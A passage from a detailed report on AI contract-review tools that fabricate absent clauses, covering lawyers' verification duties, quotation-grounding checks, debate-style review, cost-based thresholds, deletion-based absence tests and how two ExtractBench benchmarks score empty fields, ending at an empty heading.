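People may also check AI output mainly after a bad experience. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking AI output more often. People have few chances to learn this way from silent fabrications in contracts, because a false liability cap, for example, may go unnoticed until someone makes a claim.

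Court filings show that lawyers miss even fabrications that are easy to check. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in a minute, yet courts addressed AI errors in more than 1,400 cases over three years, according to a tally described in Scientific American. That total includes filings by people without lawyers, and there is no count of the filings that lawyers checked properly, so it doesn't give a failure rate. The Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned one lawyer who promised to stop citing made-up precedents and then cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. Opposing lawyers and judges look up citations, but nobody has a similar reason to look for a clause that a contract lacks.

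### What professional guidance asks of lawyers

Professional guidance leaves responsibility with the lawyer. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders, summarises the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 as requiring lawyers to understand the risks of generative AI, verify all its outputs and supervise its use. *Law or Flaw* (Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek, 2026) cites a 2024 opinion from the Missouri Bar's ethics office for the rule that lawyers must review AI-assisted filings for accuracy.

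Courts have enforced similar duties for filings. In February 2025, a court sanctioned three Morgan & Morgan lawyers over motions that cited eight nonexistent cases, which the firm's own AI platform had generated. According to ACC Docket's *AI Counsel*, the court found that the lawyers had failed to make a reasonable inquiry into the law. That duty applies to court filings, but a due diligence table normally stays between lawyer and client. The duties of competence and supervision are therefore more relevant, and the likely consequence of a breach is a malpractice claim.

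The Mondaq commentary applies those duties to due diligence. It cites the ABA's Rule 1.1, on competence, and argues that "the AI missed it" would be a weak defence. It recommends that:

- a qualified reviewer check every AI finding that could affect the deal against the source document;
- reviewers also go back to a random sample of documents to look for issues the tool missed;
- the firm record which work a person has verified;
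- engagement letters disclose the use of AI and how the firm supervises it.

The first recommendation is easy to follow for a real clause, but an invented one has no source passage, and the commentary doesn't explain how far a reviewer must search before rejecting the finding. The second is aimed at omissions, but it could also expose inventions if the reviewer reads each sampled contract in full and checks every table entry against it, including those that look complete.

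Full verification can cost more than the tool saves. LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI*, an article for Australian lawyers, makes this point about legal research and cites a University of Wollongong study of "verification drift", in which users start out cautious but gradually come to trust polished answers. A firm that promises to verify every entry but budgets only for reading the linked passages will confirm the real clauses but not properly check the invented ones.

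## Designing a tool that can report absence

Reviewers struggle to find invented clauses partly because most extraction tables contain only values. Designers can help by storing where each value came from and having software check what it can before a person sees the table.

### The record for each field

For each field, the tool stores a status, a value, an evidence span (the exact passage that supports the value) and a location. Six statuses cover the cases described so far.

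| Status | When the tool uses it | Example from a version of the services agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found | The text states the value | The annual fee |
| Inferred | The value follows from passages that the tool lists | The end date, from the start date and term |
| Not found | The tool searched all of the text and found no such clause | The cap on liability |
| Unreadable | The text exists, but the tool could not read it | A fee on a smudged scan |
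| Not searched | Part of the document never reached the model | The last 50 pages of a 60-page version |
| Conflicting | Two passages give different values | An amendment with a fee of $260,000 |

Here is the record for the original agreement, with made-up wording and section numbers.

| Field | Status | Value | Evidence span | Location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual fee | Found | $240,000 | "an annual fee of $240,000" | Section 3.1 |
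| Start date | Found | 2026-03-01 | "starts on 1 March 2026" | Section 2.1 |
| Length of term | Found | 2 years | "continues for two years" | Section 2.1 |
| End date | Inferred | 2028-02-29 | "starts on 1 March 2026"; "continues for two years" | Section 2.1 |
| Cap on liability | Not found | (empty) | (empty) | Searched sections 1–12 |
| Governing law | Not found | (empty) | (empty) | Searched sections 1–12 |
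| Renewal | Not found | (empty) | (empty) | Searched sections 1–12 |

A contract can also state that there is no cap, which a lawyer would treat very differently from silence. If it provides that "nothing in this agreement limits the Supplier's liability", the status is "found" and the value is "unlimited".

Ordinary software should assign the statuses "unreadable" and "not searched", because the model has no information about text it never received. The software can record how many pages the file has, which pages produced no text, and which passages it sent to the model. If the model returns "not found" after receiving 5 of 120 passages, the software should change the status to "not searched" or send the rest of the contract. One extra pass over the whole text can cover every field the first search left empty.

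The "inferred" status needs a limit, or a model could use it for any guess. The study *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) has a rule that would work here. The rule allows only direct and numerical inferences, and a numerical comparison must list each input with a quoted value. The end date would pass because the tool can quote the start date and the term, but "Delaware, judging by the notice addresses" would fail.

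These statuses help only if the model uses them, and many of the smaller models in Usman's experiment ignored the escape values they had. The tool therefore also has to check the answers the model gives.

### The grounding rule

Zhu, Wang and Wen (2026), in *BatteryLake*, set out a formal rule for such answers. Their system collects published data on how batteries age. A language model reads the web page and the paper that accompany each dataset and extracts facts such as the battery's chemistry and capacity. For each field *f*, it returns:

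- a value *v*, or the symbol ⊥, which means that the source does not state one;
- an evidence span *e*, copied word for word;
- the source *s* that the span came from;
- a confidence score *c* between 0 and 1.

If the tool returns a value *v* rather than reporting absence (⊥), the passage *e* it cites must occur in the source text *s* and must entail *v*. Software can test exactly whether *e* occurs in *s*, but judging whether *e* entails *v* requires a person or system that understands the passage.

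In *BatteryLake*, Zhu and colleagues count any value as a hallucination when the correct answer is ⊥, even if the value is true in the world. Their instructions also forbid the model to infer a battery's chemistry from the name of the dataset, which is much like inferring Delaware law from an address. They do not report how often the extractor still makes this inference, so the paper offers a clear design but no evidence of how well that design works.

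### Checking a quotation

The first condition leads to a simple algorithm:

1. The model returns a status, value, quotation and location for the field. Any value needs a passage copied word for word.
2. The software rejects quotations that are too short to prove anything. The fact-checking study requires at least two words and eight characters, which would exclude "Delaware" on its own.
3. The software normalises the quotation and the contract in the same way. It converts both to lower case, replaces curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, and reduces each run of spaces and line breaks to one space.
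4. It searches for the quotation in the text of that one contract.
5. If there is no match, it returns the error to the model, which can correct the quotation or change its answer to "not found". After three failed attempts, the software records a seventh status, "check failed", and keeps the last error.
6. If there is a match, the software stores its position as the location. A further check then tests whether the passage supports the value.

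In *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction*, Reichenpfader, Appiagyei and colleagues (2026) used a check much like this when they extracted 53 facts from each of 24,588 abstracts about patients with sarcoma, a rare cancer. The model had to support every answer with a passage that appeared in the abstract, apart from differences in case and spacing, and it had up to three attempts.

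About 0.5 percent of the 1.3 million fields failed all three attempts, but these failures affected 20.8 percent of the abstracts. In 60.9 percent of the failed fields, the quoted passage did not occur in the abstract. Another 24.3 percent had an answer outside the permitted list, and the rest had a badly formed answer or no quotation. At the same failure rate, a review of 1,500 contracts with 41 fields each would produce about 300 failed fields, which a person could check.

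The pipeline logs each failure with its last error and stores "unknown" or an empty list when the abstract does not mention the fact. *BatteryLake* uses the same symbol, ⊥, for both cases. The symbol means that the source does not state the fact, but the algorithm also changes a value to ⊥ when its quotation fails the search. A contract tool that did this would report no cap when the contract has one that the model misquoted.

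Recording why a field is empty is not enough if a later step discards the reason. When Reichenpfader and colleagues counted how often each field had an answer, an empty field could again mean either a failure or a fact that the abstract didn't mention. They leave a standard way to handle these two cases, along with explicit negative findings, for future work.

When a model has invented a cap and gets an error about its quotation, a retry may also lead it to substitute a real but irrelevant sentence. The published failure rate counts only fields that never passed, so it doesn't show how often retries did this and how often they repaired a quotation.

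### How exact the match should be

A strict search rejects some genuine quotations. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), which collects facts about plants and animals, found 90.12 percent of its 5.4 million quotations word for word in the source. Some of the others failed only because the software had put a backslash before each quotation mark in the source text, so no quotation containing a quotation mark could match.

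Quotations from tables are more likely to fail a check against the source. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) accepted a quotation if it was at least 80 percent similar to some passage in the source. It found that 7.7 percent of quotations failed, or 1.4 percent excluding text about tables and figures. Models may misquote tables more often, but a converter can also scramble a table so badly that a correct quotation no longer matches. This matters for contract review because contracts often put their prices in schedules laid out as tables.

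Designers can loosen the search in several ways, and each lets through errors that matter in a contract:

- **Similarity.** *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether research papers are new, accepts a quotation when its matching score exceeds 0.6. "The Supplier shall not be liable for more than $420,000" has nine of its ten words in common with the same sentence about $240,000.
- **Ellipses.** *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test of quotations in medical answers, accepts a quotation with gaps if at least two fragments of ten or more characters occur in the right order. Suppose a contract provides that "the Supplier's total liability is unlimited" and, two pages later, that the customer pays "$240,000 a year". The quotation "the Supplier's total liability … $240,000 a year" would pass.
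- **Ignoring punctuation.** If the software removes everything except letters and digits, "$2,400.00" and "$240,000" both become "240000".

For contracts, it is safer to normalise only case, spacing and the style of quotation marks and dashes, and to require all fragments of a quotation to come from the same clause. More genuine quotations will then fail the check, but a reviewer can deal with these if the tool marks them "check failed" instead of deleting them.

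### What the search catches and what it passes

Suppose a tool reports a liability cap of $240,000 for some version of the services agreement. The search result depends on the passage the model quotes.

| Quoted passage | Result | What is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cap that the model made up | Rejected | The words are not in the contract |
| The sentence that sets the annual fee | Passed | It does not support a cap |
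| A clause that excludes indirect losses | Passed | It is under the wrong heading |
| A cap that a later amendment deleted | Passed | It is out of date |
| A cap from another customer's contract | Rejected, if the software searches only this contract | It belongs to a different deal |

The search catches invented wording, which is the hardest error for a reviewer to disprove. When other errors get through, the reviewer still has a real passage to read.

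Searching for the value alone is a weaker check. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes searching the original paper for each extracted number and deleting any that do not appear. The search accepts several formats, so "21%" in the paper is enough to confirm 21.3 percent. An invented cap of $240,000 would pass a search like this because the annual fee is also $240,000.

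Shabih and colleagues also check the numbers against each other. A solar cell's efficiency can be calculated from three other measurements, and they discard any record in which the figures are inconsistent by more than a small margin. Contracts have fewer such relationships, but software can check that the end date fits the start date and term, or that the total value equals the annual fee multiplied by the number of years. It can't calculate from the other fields whether there is a cap.

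A tool can catch a superseded clause only if it reads the amendments with the original agreement and identifies which document prevails. Zhu and colleagues write that their system shows a reviewer both passages when two sources conflict, but their published algorithm replaces the first value without a warning whenever the model gives the second a higher confidence score. That would be a mistake for contracts, because the parties' amendment prevails regardless of the model's confidence scores.

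### Evidence from court judgments

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant measurement of a source check in *From Judgments to Issues*. They used a language model to break Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and list the authorities that the judge relied on for each one. Software then searched the judgment for each authority, first by its wording, then by a standard identifier, and finally by its number and year appearing close together. Two tax-law experts checked the results for 50 judgments.

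| | Before the check | After the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citations listed | 264 | 228 |
| Hallucinated | 31 (11.7%) | 2 (0.9%) |
| Valid | 233 | 226 |

The check removed 29 of the 31 hallucinated citations and 7 of the 233 valid ones (3 percent). The two hallucinated citations it missed were to court decisions. Both named the wrong court, but their number and year matched figures in the judgment. An invented cap equal to the annual fee could pass the check in the same way, because its amount would also match a figure in the document.

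Twenty of the 31 hallucinations were "principles of law", and 12 of those were phrases that appeared in the judgment but weren't recognised legal principles. A text search alone would have passed them. Piccioli and colleagues caught them with a list of 182 accepted principles that the experts had drawn up. Nobody could make a similar list of every way to draft a liability cap, so a contract tool needs another way to catch text that is in the contract but has been put under the wrong heading.

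Even after the check, the experts considered more than a quarter of the remaining citations irrelevant to the issue, though most of these appeared in the judgment.

The sarcoma study found a similar pattern. Two medical reviewers assessed the answers for 100 abstracts, and a third settled their disagreements. The pipeline gave 1,115 answers, each with a passage that appeared in the abstract, but 56 answers (5 percent) were wrong. For 34 of those, the correct entry was no answer. Reichenpfader and colleagues explain that a genuine passage can describe a different tumour, give background information, or measure a period from the wrong starting point.

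The reviewers did not look for facts that the pipeline had missed, so the study can't show how many true answers the check cost.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports a better result from a much smaller sample. A clinician checked ten facts that a model had extracted from medical consultations and found that the quotation supported the fact every time. According to the paper, ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate of 90 percent and rules out only rates below about 70 percent.

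A tool that can only copy text has the same weakness. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) answers questions about research papers entirely in copied passages, so every answer would pass a text search. But when a small model trained for the task selected the passages, only about 65 percent of the words it chose were ones that human annotators had marked, and it found only 45 percent of the marked words.

### Asking first whether the clause exists

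The question "What is the cap on liability?" presupposes that there is one. A tool can split it into two steps:

1. Does this contract contain a clause that sets a maximum amount for a party's liability? If so, copy it out.
2. What maximum does this clause set?

The tool sends the model the second question only if the first answer is yes and the quotation passes the search. With it, the tool sends only the quoted clause, not the whole contract. If the model has mistakenly quoted a clause that excludes indirect losses, this second step can reveal the mistake, because the clause contains no maximum. Sending only the clause also keeps the annual fee out of the model's input, unless the clause mentions the fee. But some caps refer to an amount in a schedule, so the tool has to fetch that schedule as well.

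A tool can cover both questions in one request instead of two if the schema puts the existence field before the amount. If the amount came first, the model would fill in whether there was a cap after it had already written "$240,000".

Yadav and Gurugubelli used this order in their audit of CUAD contracts, putting the true-or-false field for absence before the text. The four models still reported 8 to 19 percent of absent clauses as present, so the order does not solve the problem by itself. The audit did not test the reverse order, so it does not show how much the order helps.

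### Checking with the same model or another one

A model can also review its own answer. *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (2025) added a self-verification step to a prompt that extracts when a patient's symptoms began, and F1 rose from 0.86 to 0.94. The test covered a single field, and F1 alone doesn't show whether the step removed invented answers or found missed ones.

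When a model omits a clause, it gives no quotation to check, but a second model may report the clause and expose the gap. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, used both quotations and a second model. Two models read the records of a satellite test and each filled in 76 fields, which a program then used to set vibration limits. By default, the software accepted a value only if both models gave it. If they disagreed, it could still accept a value that matched the measurement files and did not contradict its quotation.

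The checks stopped all 17 errors, some real and some planted, in the fields that the program used. Without the checks, 16 would have reached the calculation. But the system could also check values against the laws of physics and files from the test equipment, and contract reviewers rarely have anything equivalent. The task was also fairly easy, since handwritten rules scored perfectly on the text they were written for.

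Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they lean toward the same answers, as Arbel and Hoffman's six models did. If two models both lean toward a cap of twelve months' fees, their agreement on that cap adds little.

### A debate about each clause

Yadav and Gurugubelli tested a more elaborate check on 120 of the CUAD contracts. They took the answers that Gemma 4 26B had given and had the same model review them in six roles:

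- The Skeptic challenges the answer with questions that suit the type of clause. For an amount, it asks whether the contract states that exact figure or whether the figure is just a common one.
- The Supporter defends the answer, using only word-for-word quotations.
- The Re-extractor starts again from the contract if the Skeptic finds that the answer uses the wrong clause.
- The Arbiter breaks a deadlock after two rounds and keeps the original answer unless the evidence against it is strong.
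- The Verifier searches the contract independently and checks whether the clause fits the definition.
- The Judge reads all of this and decides.

Two rules make it harder for the Judge to change "absent" to "present" than the reverse. It can make that change only if the Verifier confirms the clause and the debate ends in agreement. Changing "present" to "absent" does not require both conditions, but the Judge cannot do it if the Verifier has confirmed that the clause exists.

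| | Before the debate | After the debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absent clauses reported as present | 524 | 287 |
| False-acceptance rate (FAR) | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| False-rejection rate (FRR) | 15.8% | 14.4% |
| Real clauses reported with wrong content | 642 | 641 |
| Share of findings that are false (implied) | 29% | 18% |

The debate removed 45 percent of the false detections, and the model also missed slightly fewer real clauses. A stricter cutoff alone would have reduced false detections but increased missed clauses, so the extra steps must have made the model better at telling present clauses from absent ones. On the same 120 contracts, Llama 3.3 70B had a slightly lower FAR of 7.6 percent but missed 17.9 percent of the real clauses.

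FAR fell by 8.2 points for obligations and rights, but by only 3.6 points for numeric clauses such as liability caps.

#### Why the content did not improve

Yadav and Gurugubelli attribute the unchanged content errors to shared priors. The Skeptic and the original extractor are the same model, so they have the same expectations about what contracts contain. When the question is whether a clause exists, the Supporter has to produce a passage, and failing to find one counts against the clause's existence regardless of those expectations. But when the clause exists, both sides can quote it, and a model that treated an exception as unimportant during extraction will probably do so again during review.

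The scoring could also explain the result, because it penalised any difference in exceptions or conditions from the text that CUAD's annotators had highlighted. Debating the contract could not show the model how much of a clause the annotators had highlighted. Repeating the experiment with a different model as the Skeptic would help separate the two explanations, because different priors should reduce the first kind of error but not the second.

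#### How much of this was the debate

The Skeptic and the Supporter agreed in 99.94 percent of cases, and 87.9 percent of the debates ended after one round, so argument between the roles probably contributed little. Much of the benefit may have come from the Verifier's independent search, which would take far less computation to run alone. Yadav and Gurugubelli did not test a simpler version.

The experiment was also a single run with one model, chosen because it had the worst overall score on these contracts. A model that starts with fewer errors may improve less.

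### The price in missed clauses

Any check that rejects inventions will also reject some true findings. The citation check deleted 3 percent of them. The same loss would raise GPT-5.2's FRR from 11.6 percent to 14.3 percent, and a 10 percent loss would raise it to 20.4 percent.

Llama 3.3 70B, the most cautious model in the main audit, shows that a tool can be too cautious. It missed 52.8 percent of the numeric clauses and reported fewer than one in eight of them with the right content. A company that used it to look for liability caps and minimum orders would see few invented terms but would miss about half of the real ones.

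A separate status for doubtful cases reduces this drawback. Without one, a tool's error rates can depend heavily on how one counts the uncertain cases, as they did for a checker called bibtex-updater in *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for software that checks whether academic citations are real. The checker reached a verdict on 86 percent of the citations in one test set and was uncertain about the rest.

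| Treatment of uncertain citations | Fabricated citations caught | Genuine citations flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 99.2% | 5.6% |
| Count them as genuine | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Count them as fabricated | 98.7% | 14.0% |

A contract tool that turns every "check failed" into either "found" or "not found" leads to one of the results in the last two rows. If the tool keeps "check failed" as a separate status, a person can review just those entries.

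### Choosing a threshold

How cautious a tool should be depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that the clause exists, given everything the tool has found. Let *F* be the cost of reporting a clause that isn't there, and *M* the cost of missing one that is. Reporting the clause has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and leaving it out has an expected cost of *pM*. The tool should therefore report the clause when

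*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

For a liability cap, a false report may be the worse error, because the supplier might buy too little insurance. If a false report costs four times as much as an omission, the threshold is 80 percent. For automatic renewal, an omission may be worse, because a customer who doesn't know about the clause might have to pay for another year. If the omission costs four times as much, the threshold is 20 percent. A single threshold for the whole table would be wrong for at least one of these fields.

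The tool can also send the entry to a person for review. Suppose a review costs $50 and is always correct, a false cap costs $1,000 on average, and a missed cap costs $250.

| Probability that the cap exists | Cost of reporting it | Cost of "not found" | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | $30 | $243 | $50 | Report it |
| 85% | $150 | $213 | $50 | Review |
| 50% | $500 | $125 | $50 | Review |
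| 10% | $900 | $25 | $50 | "Not found" |

With these costs, the tool should report the cap without review only when *p* is above 95 percent, and "not found" without review only when *p* is below 20 percent.

*BatteryLake* uses the same idea to plan how much people have to check. The rate of undetected errors is the share of fields the tool accepts automatically multiplied by the error rate among them. For example, if the tool accepts 80 percent of the fields and people check the other 20 percent, a 2 percent error rate among the accepted fields leaves undetected errors in 1.6 percent of all fields. Zhu and colleagues set stricter thresholds for the most important fields, so that a person almost always reviews them.

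A buyer who can't adjust a tool's threshold can still use the costs to choose between models. For the average CUAD contract, with 13 types of clause present and 28 absent, the expected cost of errors is

28 × FAR × *F* + 13 × FRR × *M*.

Given the error rates in the main audit, Llama 3.3 70B is the best choice if an omission is less than about 1.4 times as bad as a false report. GPT-5.2 is best between 1.4 and 2.2 times, and Gemini 3 Flash is best above that. Qwen3 32B is never the best choice. This comparison weights all clauses equally, and Llama's poor record on numeric clauses would rule it out for anyone who mainly wants to know about caps.

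The threshold formula also needs a reliable value of *p*. A model's own confidence score may not be reliable, because models can be badly calibrated. The developer has to compare the scores for each field separately with the model's accuracy on contracts for which people have already established the correct answers.

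## Testing a tool for fabrication

To set a tool's threshold or choose between two tools, a team needs contracts for which it already knows the answers. Some must lack the clauses the tool looks for. If every test contract has a liability cap, the tool can't invent one, and the team learns nothing about its false-acceptance rate (FAR).

### How ordinary tests miss fabrication

This flaw is easy to build into a test set, because someone testing whether a tool can find liability caps will naturally collect contracts that have them. A scoring program can have the same effect if it skips every field that is blank in the answer key, as Pelgrom and Grahn did with their receipts.

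The table compares two imaginary tools that are equally good at finding clauses. The counts are for the average CUAD contract, which has 13 of the 41 clause types and lacks the other 28.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present clauses found | 95% | 95% |
| Absent clauses reported as present (FAR) | 2% | 40% |
| True findings per contract | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| False findings per contract | 0.6 | 11.2 |
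| Share of findings that are false | 4% | 48% |

The team has to score questions about absent clauses separately, because overall accuracy barely distinguishes Tool A from Tool B. Both score 95 percent when every clause in the test questions is present. If 5 percent of the questions concern absent clauses, Tool A scores about 95 percent and Tool B about 93, and a buyer might accept that difference for a lower price.

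A correct answer also doesn't prove that a tool read the relevant text. Arbel and Hoffman hid one clause in each of 119 contracts and had six models choose its content from four options. All six chose correctly for 87 of the contracts. A tool that lost the page with the clause could therefore still return the right value for many standard contracts.

An easy control is to run the model with only the contract's title, as Arbel and Hoffman did. If the model gets a field right from the title alone, a correct answer for that field on the full contract is weak evidence that it read the clause.

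### Deleting a known clause

An absence probe is a test question whose correct answer the tester knows to be "not in the document". A tester can make one by deleting a clause from a real contract.

Suppose a signed version of the services agreement caps the supplier's liability at $1 million in section 9.2. The tester searches for the section number, the amount and any defined term, then reads the whole contract for anything the searches missed.

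| Location | Text | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 9.2 | "The Supplier's total liability shall not exceed $1,000,000" | Delete, and renumber what follows |
| Contents page | "9.2 Limit of liability" | Delete |
| Section 1 | "'Liability Cap' means the amount in section 9.2" | Delete |
| Section 7.4 | "Payments under this indemnity do not count towards the Liability Cap" | Delete |
| Section 12.6 | "Sections 6, 8 and 9.2 survive termination" | Remove the reference to 9.2 |
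| Section 10.1 | "The Supplier shall carry insurance of at least $1,000,000" | Keep |

The insurance clause stays because it is a separate duty, and a contract without a cap could easily contain it. The full test goes like this:

1. Run the tool on the original contract. It should report the $1 million cap and quote section 9.2. If it misses the cap here, a later "not found" proves nothing.
2. Make the edits in the table.
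3. Ask a lawyer who hasn't seen the original whether the edited contract limits the supplier's liability. If the lawyer finds a limit, fix the edits.
4. Save the edited contract in the original file format, so that it goes through the same conversion, and upload it to an empty workspace. Otherwise the tool's search could retrieve the original.
5. Run the tool again with the same settings and compare every field, not only the cap.

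The correct answer is now "not found". Other answers point to different faults:

| Answer for the cap | Likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| $240,000 (twelve months' fees) | The model invented a typical cap from the annual fee |
| $1,000,000, quoting the insurance clause | The model put real text under the wrong heading |
| $1,000,000, quoting the deleted clause | The tool still has access to the original contract |
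| "The amount stated in section 9.2" | The tester left a cross-reference in the contract |

If unrelated fields change as well, the edit may have damaged the file, or the tool's answers may vary between runs. Running the tool on the original file several times shows how much its answers vary.

When a clause is deleted from a document, a tester can mistake a sound inference from the remaining text for a fabrication. In the injured worker's fee agreement, Arbel and Hoffman hid the clause on settling without the law firm's consent. Other sections still set the firm's percentage, gave it a lien (a legal claim) on money the client received, and protected it if the client dismissed it after a written settlement offer. Those sections suited their experiment, which examined how much the rest of a contract reveals. In a deletion test, a tool could reasonably infer from them that the firm would be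 paid, and the tester should mark the answer wrong only if the tool presents that inference as a stated term.

A careless deletion can also leave broken cross-references in the contract. Roy Choudhury and colleagues count these as a type of flaw in their own right, so a tool that reacts to one may be responding to the broken reference instead of the missing clause. For each edit, they store the original text, the altered text, the type of change and its location, a practice worth copying because it lets anyone who disputes a result see exactly what changed. Their altered contracts average about three edits each, but a deletion test is easier to interpret with one missing clause per copy.

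If the test uses a public contract, the model may also remember the deleted clause from its training data. Arbel and Hoffman reduced this risk by taking their first three contracts from PACER, the US federal courts' paid document system, which is hard to copy in bulk. A company can use its own unpublished contracts.

Even a careful deletion can leave traces in a contract, so a good test also includes unaltered contracts that a lawyer has read in full and found to lack the clause.

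### Blank, shortened and wrong files

Other tests change the file instead of a clause. They check whether the tool notices that it has little or nothing to read.

| File submitted | Correct response | Fault it can expose | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank pages named "Acme services agreement 2026.pdf" | "Unreadable" for every field | The model answers from the file name and schema | Software may reject a blank file before the model sees it, so passing is no evidence about smudged scans |
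| The first ten pages of a 60-page contract | "Not found" for clauses on later pages, ideally with a warning that the file is incomplete | The model fills in the rest of the contract | The first ten pages may describe a later clause |
| A staff newsletter with the contract's file name | "Not found" for every field, ideally with a warning | The model trusts the file name over the text | If the tester uses another contract instead, some fields may have real answers |

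Submitting a shortened file doesn't reveal whether the tool itself shortens long files, as the Veterans Affairs tool did. To test that, the tester submits a complete contract with a known clause on its last page. The clause should be unusual enough that a model couldn't easily guess it.

### Clauses the contract would never have

A tester can also ask for a term that the contract would not contain, such as the pet deposit in a services agreement. The tool should return "not found". Roig's questions about nonexistent tenants work the same way.

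Asking for a clause that doesn't belong in the contract, such as a pet deposit in a services agreement, takes little effort, because nobody needs to edit the contract or search it closely. A tool that invents a pet deposit probably fills every field it is given. Passing is much weaker evidence of reliability, because a tool is more likely to invent a clause that services agreements usually have, such as a liability cap. The hardest probes ask for clauses that nearly every contract of that type has but this one lacks. A tester should report results for the easy and hard probes separately, since the easy ones can lower the average fabrication rate.

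Every set of absence probes also needs matching questions about clauses that are present, like Usman's support tickets with transcripts. Otherwise, a tool that always answered "not found" would get a perfect score.

### Changing a usual value to an unusual one

The tester changes a standard term, for example by replacing "within 30 days" with "within 47 days" in the payment clause, and reruns the tool. If the tool returns 30 days instead of 47, the model has restored the usual value.

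Comparing accuracy on the original and altered contracts gives a rough estimate of how often the tool guesses. Let *r* be the share of clauses the tool reads correctly, and *g* the chance that a guess matches the usual value. If all the original contracts have the usual value, accuracy is

- *r* + (1 − *r*)*g* on the originals, where a guess can be right;
- *r* on the altered copies, where a guess of the usual value is wrong.

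If the tool reads 90 percent of the clauses correctly and guesses the rest, and 80 percent of its guesses match the usual value, it scores 98 percent on the originals and 90 percent on the altered copies. Testing only on the originals therefore misses eight out of every ten reading failures.

Arbel and Hoffman's work shows that a test made of easily guessed terms would barely show whether a model had the contract. On one set of 60 agreements, their models correctly predicted which side should win a dispute 76 percent of the time from a description alone, and 82 percent when they also had the contract with the relevant clause hidden. From a larger set, Arbel and Hoffman selected the disputes that other models mostly got wrong without the contract. On those, access to the contract raised accuracy from 26 to 49 percent.

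They also tried to predict the hard cases by screening with two weaker models, which worked once and failed once. It is safer to run the model under test without the contract and choose terms it guesses wrong.

A changed-value test can mislead if "30 days" also appears in a payment schedule, because the contract then contradicts itself and "conflicting" is the right status. If the changed value is absurd, such as "4,700 days", a tool that reports it and flags a probable typing error has responded correctly, and the tester shouldn't penalise the flag. Errors on this test, like other misreported clauses, don't count towards FAR.

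### Two benchmarks called ExtractBench

Published benchmarks could save a buyer some of this work, but their scores depend on how they treat empty fields. Two benchmarks released in 2026 are both called *ExtractBench* but have different rules. Ferguson and colleagues at the AI company Contextual AI released the first, described earlier, in February. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) at LlamaIndex, which sells an extraction product called LlamaExtract, released the second in July.

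The February rules distinguish an explicit null from a missing field name. Under these rules, a value counts as a hallucination if the answer key has null, and a missing field name counts as an omission if the answer key has a value. The July rules treat a missing field name as null. They give credit for a correct null and count an invented value as an error in both precision and recall.

Suppose a tool returns four of the six fields for the original services agreement, which has no cap, governing law or renewal clause.

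| Field | Answer key | Output | February rules | July rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual fee | $240,000 | $240,000 | Correct | Correct |
| Start date | 2026-03-01 | 2026-03-01 | Correct | Correct |
| Length of term | Two years | Key missing | Omission | Wrong |
| Cap on liability | null | $240,000 | Hallucination | Wrong |
| Governing law | null | null | Correct | Correct |
| Renewal | null | Key missing | Missing, not null | Correct |

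Under the July rules, precision, recall and F1 are all 4/6, or 67 percent. Under the February rules, the output has three correct fields, one omission, one hallucination and one key that the tool should have returned as null. This assumes that the schema lets the tool leave keys out. If the schema required every key, the output would break it and would score zero on every field under the February benchmark.

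Suppose a second tool returns the fee, misses the start date and the length of term, and correctly returns null for the other three fields. It also scores 67 percent under the July rules, though it has invented nothing. The February rules would distinguish the two tools, because the second has two omissions and no hallucinations.

The July rules also reward empty output when most fields are absent from the contract. On a contract that contains 8 of the 41 clause types, a tool that returned an empty JSON object would score 33/41, or 80 percent.

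The two sets of headline results look as if they describe different technologies:

| | February | July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | 35 | 370 |
| Pages | 2,076 | 4,869 |
| Systems tested | 6 models | 14 models and products |
| Best overall result | Gemini 3 Flash: 6.9% of fields passed | LlamaExtract Agentic Plus: F1 of 95.6% |

Most of the difference comes from the tasks and the scoring. In February, every field in an invalid output counted as failed. No model produced valid output for the 369-field financial reports, which supplied 84 percent of all scored fields. Without those reports, the models passed 28 percent of fields. On the ten credit agreements, the documents most like ordinary contracts, four models passed 81 to 87 percent. Both Claude models scored zero because their provider limited PDFs to 100 pages.

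In July, the coding tool Codex with GPT-5.5 came second, at 93.6 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 79.8 percent, but its score fell from 87.9 percent on documents of up to ten pages to 27.9 percent on those over 50 pages. LlamaIndex designed the test, and its own product won. The ten legal documents are texts such as bankruptcy filings and sanctions lists, not commercial agreements.

The instructions differed too. The February prompt asked for "all the required information" and didn't mention null, while the July prompts told general models and coding tools to use null for anything not in the document. A buyer should test a product with the same instructions it will have in actual use.

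Buyers most need to know how often a system fills a field that should be empty, but neither paper's main results give that rate. Although Zhang and colleagues describe inventing values for blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense forms, their scores for those forms don't separate invented values from misread ones or from documents for which a system returned nothing.

The July answer key could also hide some fabrications. For real documents other than scanned forms, a value became a candidate answer if several extraction systems agreed on it, and people reviewed the disagreements. If every system had invented the same value, the key could have recorded it as correct. Zhang and colleagues used systems from different model families to avoid shared mistakes, but different models can still fail on the same documents. Across Arbel and Hoffman's 119 contracts, the correlation between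 two models' errors averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same contracts.

### How many probes are enough

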